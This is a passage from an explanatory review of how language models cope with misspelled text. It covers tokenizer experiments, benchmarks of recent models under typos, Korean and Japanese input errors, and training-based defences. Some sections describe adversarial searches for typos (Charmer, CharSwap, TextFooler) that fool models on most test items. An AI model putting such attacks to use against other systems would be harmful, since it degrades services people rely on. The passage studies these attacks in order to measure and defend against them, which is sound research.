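The same arithmetic matters for *How Perturbations Propagate*, which compared six kinds of noise on 300 Wikipedia passages. The paper measured how much of GPT-2's continuation changed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Change to the passage | At a 5% rate | At a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 0.51 | 0.80 |
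| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Typos in 5 percent of characters do about as much damage to GPT-2 as random words at a rate somewhat below 30 percent. This comparison is fairer than one with random words at 5 percent, where typos look far worse, because a 5 percent character rate puts an error in nearly a quarter of five-letter words. Equal damage is still a poor result for GPT-2, since a misspelled word, unlike a random one, keeps most of the original letters.

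The continuation can also change without getting worse, and typos appear less harmful on the study's other measure, the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which rises as they become harder for the model to predict. It rose from 3.9 on clean text to 5.9 with 5 percent typos and 7.4 with 30 percent random words. By this measure, GPT-2 did seem to get some information from the remaining letters.

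### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing existing models can't isolate the tokenizer, because they also differ in design and training. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models with about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture, the same sources of text and the same starting values wherever their vocabularies overlapped. Only the tokenizer differed. They then asked easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many days there are in a week, in a normal and an altered form. The score is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

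loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy on altered questions) / normal accuracy

These are the results for five of the tokenizers. The last column averages thirteen tests of noise in five languages, including typos, missing letters and scanning errors.

| Tokenizer | English typos | English neighbouring keys | Turkish typos | All noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
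| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Aya | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average of all fourteen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The tokenizer makes some difference, but I can't tell which of its properties matters. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doct" whole and does worst on English typos, while Llama 3.2's cuts the same word into three pieces and ties for best. The rankings also change from one test to the next. English has 1,180 questions across 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 for each, so I would not draw conclusions from any one cell of this table, where a single question can move the score by three or four points.

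TokenMonster has the smallest average drop in accuracy over the whole benchmark, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears, whereas many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front. But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on normal questions (76 percent, against an average of 84), so its accuracy had less room to fall.

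In one of their examples, changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly. Both words have their own tokens, so the tokenizer did not split the misspelling. The six models failed to correct it from the rest of the sentence, as a person would.

### What byte-level models settle

Splitting words into odd pieces is only part of the problem, since a model that reads single bytes avoids such splits but can still fail on typos. ByT5's tokenizer did well overall in Altıntaş and colleagues' noise tests, especially in Turkish, where its loss from neighbouring-key errors was 0.13, compared with an average of 0.24. In English, however, it came ninth out of fourteen on typos. Its loss on decorative Unicode letters was 0.53, exactly the average, because a fancy "a" that people can easily recognise consists of entirely different bytes from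 an ordinary one.

The comparison put ByT5 at a disadvantage because it trained on less text than the other models. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, but ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word and the others need fewer than two. ByT5 therefore trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the others on between 216 and 477 gigabytes. Four further models that trained on equal amounts of text showed the same patterns of robustness, which suggests that the disadvantage wasn't decisive.

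Tao and colleagues ran a similar test with CANINE, an encoder that reads characters. They gave CANINE and three subword encoders the same final training, then replaced 10 percent of the characters. CANINE kept 70 percent of its normal score, while the others kept 49 to 55 percent. All four handled missing words about equally well.

On these figures, the subword models lost 47 percent on average, while CANINE, which does not split words, lost 30 percent. Splitting might therefore account for roughly a third of the subword models' loss. This estimate is crude because CANINE's design and earlier training also differ from those of the other three models.

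Character and byte models show that a model can fail on misspellings without using subword tokens. Belinkov and Bisk's character-based translation system, which lost four fifths of its German score when letters were swapped, had already suggested this. These models can't show how much better a given subword model would be if it took bytes as input, because changing the input also changes how much text the model processes and how long its sequences are.

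### Do models use the letters or the context?

A model that receives "do", "ct" and "ro" could work out the word from those pieces or from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two sources. They took 7,556 samples from a reading-comprehension dataset and scrambled some or all of the inner letters of one long word in each, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They also replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words with underscores. They tested all 25 combinations of five scrambling levels and five context levels on Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

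To see whether a model had recovered the word, they compared its vector for the last piece of the scrambled word with its vector for the intact word at each layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

The vectors for the scrambled and original words had nothing in common at the input, but they grew more similar from layer to layer. By the end, they matched almost perfectly when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were scrambled. Removing context made almost no difference at either level of scrambling, apart from a slight drop in similarity when no other words were left. People, by contrast, rely more on context as the letters become less helpful, according to the reading research that Wei and colleagues cite.

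This is good evidence that the Llama models can reassemble a mildly scrambled word from its pieces, but weaker evidence that they ignore context. All the test words had at least ten letters, and almost anyone can identify "relatinioshp" without context. Short words such as "form" and "from" would be a better test. Models of this type also process text from left to right, so the words after the scrambled one can't affect its vector, and hiding them was bound to have no effect.

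Wei and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, concentrate on the pieces of the scrambled word. The same heads did so at every level of scrambling. Their total attention to these pieces rose as scrambling increased, but this may only be because a badly scrambled word has more pieces.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about context. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition, so that "young" became "youneg", which the tokenizer split into "you" and "neg". As a control, they split the correct word into the same number of pieces ("y" and "oung"). They then looked for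 neurons that were more active for the typo than for either correct version.

Many of these neurons were in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with combining information from the whole text. Tsuji and colleagues infer that models use wide context to repair typos. Their evidence is indirect, whereas Wei and colleagues removed the context. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. A three-word definition with a damaged "young" leaves more to guess than a long word with a few letters out of order.

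Switching off these neurons is a more direct test, and the results count against the idea that they specialize in typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy fell from 86 to 73 percent on definitions with a typo and slightly more, from 100 to 84 percent, on definitions without one. The neurons probably help the model process words in general, a task that typos make harder.

*How Perturbations Propagate* also compared GPT-2's internal vectors for clean and altered text, and found them least alike after character noise and typos. But the paper notes that if a typo splits one token into two, every later token shifts by one place and the comparison pairs the wrong tokens. Its method of restoring individual attention heads to their clean state works only when the number of tokens stays the same, so it covers replaced and shuffled tokens but not typos.

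### Training objective and training data

Models with the same tokenizer can respond very differently to typos, so training must matter too. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the base and large versions of plain BERT declined under character noise at rates of k = 12.9 and 24.2. Four sentence encoders built on BERT, with the same tokenizer, had rates between 7.2 and 8.7. The difference is that these four had further training to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. (Plain BERT never learned to produce sentence vectors, so part of its fast decline may come from being tested on a job it wasn't trained for.)

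This training also makes models more alike. Tao and colleagues trained eight encoders of different designs this way, and the variation among them fell from 14.3 to 2.8 percent under word noise, but only from 29.7 to 13.0 percent under character noise. They attribute the increased similarity to the training objective and the remaining differences under character noise to the models' tokenizers.

The third explanation is that models see too few misspellings in training. This can also affect the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built from web text full of "teh" is more likely to give "teh" its own token than one built from edited text. Adding noise to the training data helps. When Tao and colleagues trained a BERT encoder partly on pairs of clean and misspelled sentences, it kept 59 percent of its score, instead of 52 percent, at 10 percent character noise.

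An experiment on language models complicates the explanation. Further training on text with character noise cut the effect of such noise on the models' predictions from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no change. Training on text with word noise, in which words are missing, also cut it to 0.17. If training on missing words helps with typos as much as training on typos does, the models can't be learning particular misspellings. They may be learning to rely less on any single token, or the extra training may have helped by itself.

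The studies disagree most about the effect of model size. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with one tokenizer, and their average losses were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size, except for noise, the category that includes typos. Tsuji and colleagues found that size clearly helped. With one typo, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 86 percent at 2 billion parameters to 95 percent at 27 billion. Yet in Tao and colleagues' tests, the three largest of the 18 language models changed their predictions the most under character noise. Perhaps the results seem to conflict because a changed prediction is not always wrong.

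Tokenization and training data are probably parts of the same explanation. The tokenizer splits a readable typo into a sequence of tokens that the model has rarely seen, and how well the model handles it depends on what it learned about such sequences in training. None of these studies separated the two factors, which would require training subword and byte-level models on the same text, once with few misspellings and once with many.

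## Do current large language models still fail on misspelled text?

Current large language models can read most misspelled text, but typos still make them get some questions wrong. In the tests described here, random typos lowered the average scores of leading models from 2025 and 2026 by 4 to 15 points. The newest flagship model in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, so these results may not hold for the best models of December 2026.

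### Fully scrambled sentences

In 2023, GPT-4 could already restore scrambled sentences that most people would struggle to read. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) used 418 sentences from news quizzes too recent for the models to have memorized. In each word, they shuffled either all the letters, all but the first, or all but the first and last, and they left numerals unchanged. The models then had to restore the original sentence, for example by turning "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" back into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters".

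The score is the share of the damage that a model repairs, measured in edit distance:

recovery rate = 1 − (edits between restored and original) / (edits between scrambled and original)

GPT-4 scored above 95 percent on all three kinds of scrambling. GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model), Falcon-180B and Llama 2 70B scored nearly as high when the first and last letters stayed in place, but much lower as more letters moved.

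In a second test, the models answered questions about scrambled passages. Models can guess some answers without the passage, so Cao and colleagues also tested them on passages with random letters in place of the words. GPT-4's improvement over its score on the random-letter passages was 87.8 percent as large with fully scrambled text as with normal text. This test is easier than restoring a sentence, because the answer options were spelled normally. Given "oJn amRh", a model only has to match it to "Jon Rahm" in a list of four golfers.

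Cao and colleagues also scrambled mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over four sets of worked examples in the prompt, from normal to fully scrambled:

| Model | Normal questions | Fully scrambled questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.5 | 31.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 46.6 | 28.9 |

GPT-4 kept 90 percent of its score even with every word scrambled, while the other two models kept about 60 percent of theirs. But a few typos can still cause later models to make errors.

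### Random typos in 2025 and 2026 models

*Brittlebench* tested models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with random typos in about half the words. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Model | No typos | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 |

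Claude lost about four points when half the words were misspelled, a fairly small loss given that even a careless typist would misspell far fewer. GPT-5 lost more than twice as much, but misspelling may account for only part of that, because it also lost about five points when the questions were reworded without errors. Claude lost less than half a point on the reworded questions. With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in wording.

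*Brittlebench* checked whether the altered questions still had the same answer. GPT-5, as the judge, found that 99.8 percent of a sample of 2,400 kept all the information needed to answer them. The sample included deleted, merged and split words as well as typos. Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed only 89 percent of the time, which suggests that at least one of them saw a problem in a tenth or more of the questions. The judges also saw each altered question next to the original, which makes typos much easier to decipher. Some of the lost points may therefore come from questions that a person couldn't have answered either.

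Zhu and colleagues used far fewer typos, changing one letter in a tenth of the words, and did not report checking whether the meaning was preserved. They tested GPT-5.4 both with extended reasoning turned off and with it set to high. Each task had 100 questions, so the scores are percentages.

| Task | Off: no typos | Off: neighbouring key | Off: swap | High: no typos | High: neighbouring key | High: swap |
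|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| Everyday physical problems | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| School mathematics | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |

Neighbouring-key errors lowered the average by 9 points with reasoning off and by 15 with reasoning on high. These losses are surprisingly large for so few typos, given that Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4 points with half the words altered. Different tasks, different prompts and chance could each explain some of the gap. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 did 3 points better at continuing texts after letter swaps, which is surely noise.

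Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the damage worse, because the model carries early misreadings through more steps. With neighbouring-key errors, the average was 81.5 percent with reasoning off and 75.8 percent with it on high, but in samples of this size the gap is barely large enough to rule out chance. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing function words and extra spaces shrank slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, when it wrote out its reasoning. So it isn't clear that reasoning makes strong models more fragile, but it didn't make them robust in these tests.

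*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, with varying numbers of typos. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent with typos in 5 percent of the words, and only to 68.8 percent with typos in 75 percent of the words. If every typo did similar harm, the score should have fallen much further with fifteen times as many. The first few typos may have lowered the score for some reason other than making words hard to read, such as making the prompt look unusual.

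### Details that appear only once

In the table for GPT-5.4, swaps lowered scores less than neighbouring-key errors did on the three tasks without arithmetic. The average drop from swaps on those tasks was less than 2 points with reasoning off and 4 with reasoning on high. Swaps are the edit people read most easily, so on ordinary prose GPT-5.4 comes fairly close to the standard set by the reading experiments.

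On mathematics the order reverses, and swaps do more harm than neighbouring-key errors, lowering scores by 15 and 23 points. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, losing 18 points to swaps and 4 to neighbouring-key errors. This is probably because swaps sometimes change numerals, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered problem. GPT-4's results in 2023 fit this explanation, since it lost only seven points on mathematics problems when every word was scrambled but every numeral was left intact.

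Damaged numerals can't explain all of the harm, though. Zhu and colleagues also put the swaps in mathematics problems padded with irrelevant sentences, either in the relevant part or in the padding. Four smaller open-weight models lost 21 points when the swaps were in the relevant part. They lost 2.5 points when the swaps were in the padding, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. So a typo does most harm when it damages information that is needed to solve the problem and isn't available elsewhere in the text. A numeral is the clearest example, but a name or a unit could be another.

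By contrast, typos can matter less when a text repeats its important information. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small decision models on texts with typos in 20 percent of the characters. One of the models, Tev1-0.8B, changed its answer on at most 3 percent of medical triage cases, where it judged urgency from a description of the patient. The paper attributes this to redundant clinical details, since other symptoms still support the same answer when a typo obscures one.

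That is mildly reassuring for medical use, but the test had only 150 triage cases, and text of that kind often repeats information. A question about a dose may give the drug's name and the patient's weight only once each, which would make it more like the mathematics problems.

More typos lower scores on mathematics much more than they lowered GPT-4o mini's scores on knowledge questions. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5 percent of the school problems without typos, 69.2 percent with swaps in 5 percent of the words, and 16.3 percent with swaps in 30 percent. Some of those failures will again be correct answers to altered problems, but neighbouring-key errors in 30 percent of the words lowered its score nearly as much, to 19.1 percent.

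### Searched typos and altered instructions

The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all come from random typos. Typos found by searching for the most harmful ones can do much more damage. In the test by Gan and colleagues on Mistral-7B, four searched typos lowered the score by nearly four times as many points as four random ones. Charmer had a more extreme effect on an older model, Llama 2-Chat, where it succeeded on 95 percent of reviews.

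Gan and colleagues turned their altered questions into a benchmark called R²ATA, which covers school mathematics, harder reasoning tasks and general knowledge. They used open models to find the typos, then gave the same questions to larger and closed models, whose accuracy also dropped noticeably. A typo that causes errors in several unrelated models may have exposed a weakness they share, or it may have made the question ambiguous. People would need to read the altered questions to tell which.

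Typos can also occur in the instructions instead of the question. PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark, is the usual source for how much this hurts performance. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on AI legal help for people without a lawyer, cites it for performance drops of roughly 20 to 33 percent and takes them as a sign that legal AI will do much worse with such people than with lawyers. That may be right, but the range combines typos with other changes, such as grammatical errors, and comes from models that are several generations old. It is therefore poor evidence about how a 2026 model would respond to a misspelled request.

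### Why a Korean typo is a different kind of error

An English swap leaves both letters on the page, next to where they belong. Korean letters (jamo) sit together in syllable blocks, and software usually stores each block as a single character. The word for a cold, 감기 (*gamgi*), has two blocks, and the first combines ㄱ (g), ㅏ (a) and ㅁ (m). One slip on the keyboard can have quite different results:

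- If the typist leaves out ㅁ, the first block becomes 가 (*ga*) and the word becomes 가기, which is correctly spelled and means "going".
- If the typist puts ㅁ before ㅏ, the block falls apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* writes the result as three loose letters, ㄱㅁㅏ.

The first error can be detected only from context. The second replaces one character with three, so it counts as three Levenshtein edits, compared with two for an English swap. It also gives the model a sequence that rarely appears in well-formed Korean text.

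The study applied such errors at random to 5 to 25 percent of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions, leaving the four answer options unchanged. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five error rates. (For missing spaces, the rate is the share of spaces removed.)

| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Final letter dropped | Letter repeated | Letters swapped | Spaces removed |
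|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE-3.5 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

The losses look small partly because guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. At the highest error rate, EXAONE-3.5 7.8B lost up to 10 points, nearly half its lead over guessing. It also lost more than the smaller EXAONE model when letters were swapped, so a larger model isn't always more robust. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the much larger Qwen3-235B also lost accuracy, and like the small models, they lost more from errors inside syllables than from missing spaces.

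The same errors did similar or greater harm on Korean mathematics problems, where the model must produce the answer itself. With swapped letters, EXAONE-3.5 2.4B fell from 31.5 to 24.2 percent, and Qwen3-4B from 34.0 to 27.3. The errors affect only Korean syllables and leave digits intact, so these results are better evidence than the English tests that typos in words can spoil a calculation, although the models are small.

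The typos are only partly realistic. The five types cover 96 percent of nearly 730,000 recorded Korean input errors, but swapped letters, usually the most damaging type, account for only 4 percent of the keyboard errors. The study also exaggerates the damage by leaving swapped letters separate. A normal Korean keyboard would join ㅁ and ㅏ into the block 마, showing ㄱ마 instead of ㄱㅁㅏ. The study didn't test whether Korean readers could still understand the questions, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to the models.

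### Japanese typing errors

Japanese typists enter Latin letters that software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong keystroke can change every character that appears. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* gives the example of "sanka", which becomes 参加 ("participation"). If the typist enters "sanak" instead, the software produces 三亜k, which is nonsense. A reader would have to work out which keys the typist pressed and then guess which ones they meant to press.

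The study tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, altering about a tenth of the eligible characters or words at random. Swapped keystrokes lowered average accuracy from 60.9 to 56.2 percent, and wrong keystrokes lowered it to 54.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost more than the average, falling from 70.8 percent to 64.3 with swapped keystrokes and 61.5 with wrong ones. Nobody checked whether Japanese readers could recover the altered words. It seems doubtful that they always could, so these losses are weaker evidence of a flaw in the models than the losses from English swaps.

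Choosing the wrong homophone had almost no effect on average accuracy, which was 60.5 percent, even though this error completely changes a word's meaning. In one question about game consoles, "as of 2024" became "2024 original sin", because the words for "currently" and "original sin" are both pronounced *genzai*. The model still named the right console, since the question did not depend on the changed word.

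The study's method may also partly explain this result. The program could make this error only in questions containing a word from its list of soundalikes, so it may have left many questions unchanged. Two other errors that had no measurable effect may also have left many questions unchanged, because they alter only Latin letters or digits within the Japanese text.

### Restoring, answering and answering consistently

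GPT-4's success with scrambled sentences and GPT-5.4's losses from a few typos are compatible, because the tests measure different abilities. Cao and colleagues told the models that the words were scrambled and asked for the original sentence. In most other tests, a model has to notice the errors itself, decide what the writer meant and solve the problem, and only the solution is scored.

A model may also reproduce errors instead of correcting them. In *Brittlebench*, Qwen3-32B solved 37.2 percent of a set of programming tasks in their original form, but 0.9 percent after changes such as typos and split words. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models often copied the errors into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs then failed to run even if their logic was correct. On mathematics problems, where a misspelling in the working does no harm, the same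 kinds of change lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only about three points.

Even a model with a good average may answer the same question differently depending on its typos. *Brittlebench* measures this by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first part is high when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is high when the model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

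Suppose two models each answer five versions of ten questions and both score 80 percent. The first gets the same eight questions right in every version, so its brittleness is 0. The second gets each question right in four of its five versions, so its brittleness is 1. An attacker who can choose the version will find no new errors in the first model but can make the second fail on every question.

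The within-question part was more than a quarter of the total for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about half for most of the open-weight models. These scores cover every kind of change in the study, including rewording and extra spaces, so typos account for only some of the instability.

Changes in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, heavy typos lowered Tev1-0.8B's accuracy by 16 points but changed 28 percent of its answers. The test has two possible answers, so about 22 percent went from right to wrong and 6 percent from wrong to right. Across three tasks in the same study, heavy typos changed 16 percent of Tev1-0.8B's answers, compared with 8 percent for Tev1-4B and 6 percent for Nimble-9B, which are both larger models.

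A high score on clean text doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate when the text has typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy without typos, at 71.8 percent, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. The study used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so another set might give a different ratio, but the gap is large enough that it would probably remain.

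The way a test counts success can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct programming tasks in three forms: normal text, text with random typos, and correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens. They counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts worked, so a model could fail most of its attempts and still get credit. The model solved the most tasks with normal text, fewer with typos and the fewest with unusual tokens.

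That order is unexpected, because models usually cope well with unusual splits when the spelling is right. A possible explanation is that the unusual splits affected more of the text, which they probably did, since they lengthened the prompts more than the typos did.

Scoring models on the best of several attempts also favours unstable ones. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of its attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Someone who types a misspelled request once and uses the first answer has only a 20 percent chance of getting a correct one.

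## What makes a model robust to misspellings?

Large language models became better at reading typos without any known effort to make them robust. Researchers have also deliberately tried to make models robust, either by training them on misspelled text or by correcting or simplifying the text before the model reads it. Most of these defences work well against the misspellings they were designed for. They differ in how well they handle other misspellings and in how much they reduce accuracy on correctly spelled text.

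### Training on misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN, their translation system that builds each word from its letters, on text full of errors. They misspelled the source side of the whole training set, kept the English translations as they were, and trained a separate system on each kind of error. These are the BLEU scores from French to English:

| Training text | Clean | Internal swap | Full scramble | Neighbouring key | Natural errors |
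|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Internal swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Neighbouring keys | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Mix of scrambles, neighbouring keys and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

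Each system mostly handled only the kind of error it was trained on. Training on full scrambles also prepared the system for swaps, because a swap is one possible scramble, but training on swaps did not prepare it for full scrambles. Neither helped with natural errors, the kind people make. The system trained on scrambles scored 16.63 on them, slightly less than the system trained on clean text.

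The mixed system was trained on sentences that each had one randomly chosen kind of error. It coped with every kind but lost 5.6 points on clean text. Its score of 31.77 on natural errors probably overstates its robustness, because the training and test errors came from the same list of recorded misspellings. The German list has about 3,400 misspellings, few enough for a system to memorize, and a typo that isn't on it would be harder to handle. A German system trained on the list's errors scored 34.59 on natural errors, almost the same as the ordinary system's 34.79 on clean text.

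The French system trained only on natural errors did worse on clean text than on misspelled text, presumably because its training data hardly ever contained the correct spelling of about 40 percent of the words.

They also tried to deal with scrambling through the design of the system. Their meanChar model represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors:

word vector = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

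The order of the letters doesn't affect their average, so every scramble of a word has the same vector as the word itself. The model scores the same on scrambled text as on clean text, 34.26 in French. But "chien" ("dog") and "niche" ("kennel") also share a vector, as would "no", "on" and "noon" in English. The model's score was 8 points below charCNN's on clean French and only 3.73 on Czech, which Belinkov and Bisk suggest may be due to the complexity of Czech word forms. It didn't help when the letters themselves changed, scoring 4.27 on neighbouring-key errors.

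Training charCNN on scrambled words worked better than designing a model to ignore letter order. The trained charCNN scored 39.73 on scrambled French and 39.53 on clean French. Belinkov and Bisk found that its weights had become nearly equal across letter positions, so it had more or less learned to average the letters.

### Which synthetic errors help with real ones?

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that synthetic misspellings can help with natural ones after all. During training they left about 60 percent of the words alone and gave the rest a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, in equal shares. They made new misspellings each time the system went through the data. They then tested the system on recorded human errors, which it had not seen in training. These are the BLEU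 scores from German to English:

| Misspelled words in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

In the last row, training with synthetic errors recovered half the points lost to natural errors. This is better evidence than Belinkov and Bisk's result because the system couldn't have memorized the test errors. But at an error rate of 2.4 percent, close to the estimated rate of misspellings on Reddit, the system gained only 0.2 points, less than the 0.7 it lost on clean text. The result was better in French, where the system gained 1.2 points with errors in 3.3 percent of the words and lost nothing on clean text.

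Training with single random edits had no clear effect on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that much of the unusual spelling there is deliberate. "Catho" for "catholique" is five deletions away from the standard word, so such training is unlikely to help.

They also trained German systems with one kind of edit left out at a time and tested each on the densest natural errors. The system trained on the full mix scored 23.34. Without deletions the score fell to 14.96, without insertions to 18.81 and without substitutions to 20.23. Without swaps it was 23.07, so training on swaps, the edit that people read most easily, contributed almost nothing.

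Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters, which forces the system to tolerate these changes. Deletions may also matter simply because people often leave letters out. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors included no omissions, which probably explains much of why training on them did not help with natural errors.

The same method works on large language models. In 2026 Tao and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on noisy text, adjusting only about 0.5 percent of its parameters. Its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews rose by 5 percent at a noise rate of 10 percent and by 19 percent at a noise rate of 30 percent, and didn't change on clean text. Further training of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its accuracy at sorting noisy news items by 13 percent at the 30 percent rate, while its accuracy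 on clean items went from 67 to 68 percent.

Training on noisy text need not lower accuracy on clean text. However, the largest gains came at noise rates that no ordinary typist would reach. Replacing 30 percent of characters changes about five out of six five-letter words.

### Training on the worst errors

In adversarial training, a search finds misspellings that harm the model, and the model then trains on those. Michel and colleagues did this for translation by minimizing

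(1 − α) × loss on the original sentence + α × loss on the altered sentence

They measured both losses against the same reference translation, which makes sense only if the altered sentence keeps its meaning. To see how much this matters, they compared training on CharSwap misspellings with training on unconstrained attacks, which can put any word anywhere. The results below are for a French system that reads whole words and, with α set to 1, trained only on altered sentences.

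| Training | chrF on clean text | Share of chrF lost to CharSwap attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| On CharSwap attacks | 55.60 | 15.72% |
| On unconstrained attacks | 53.39 | 25.67% |

Training on CharSwap cut the damage by a third and left the clean score almost unchanged. Training on unconstrained attacks lowered the clean score and made the system slightly more vulnerable to misspellings. This would make sense if many altered sentences no longer matched their translations, because the system would be learning to translate them wrongly. With α at 0.5, the clean score recovered to 55.55, but CharSwap still lowered the score by 24.92 percent.

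This is a good practical reason to preserve meaning, apart from making a test fair. But the system replaces nearly every misspelled word with the same placeholder, so it probably learned to translate sentences with missing words rather than to read misspellings.

Training classifiers on misspellings has had mixed results. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT further on misspellings that had caused errors, generated new ones against the updated model, and repeated this until it stopped helping. Accuracy under the worst single edit rose only from 45.8 to 47.0 percent, and under two edits it fell from 24.6 to 20.2. Adding randomly misspelled reviews to the training data lowered both figures. The models learned the training examples well but still failed when the attack changed words they hadn't seen misspelled.

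Abad Rocamora and colleagues had much more success using Charmer, their search for damaging edits, to generate attacks throughout training. The share of reviews on which one edit could fool BERT fell from 64 to 20 percent, though accuracy on clean text also fell, from 92.4 to 87.2 percent. Overall, the share of reviews that BERT got right even under attack roughly doubled, from about 33 to 69 percent.

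Those figures cover only single edits found by the same search that supplied the training examples, so a different search might do more damage. The training also gave no protection against TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms and still succeeded on 95 percent of reviews. Training against a word-replacing attack gave some protection from TextFooler, but it lowered clean accuracy to 80.9 percent and made BERT slightly easier to fool with misspellings.

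### Restoring the words first

Pruthi and colleagues' main proposal is to put a word recogniser in front of the classifier without changing the classifier itself. The recogniser corrects the misspelled sentence and passes it on. One recogniser can therefore serve several classifiers, and it can be trained on any text, without labels.

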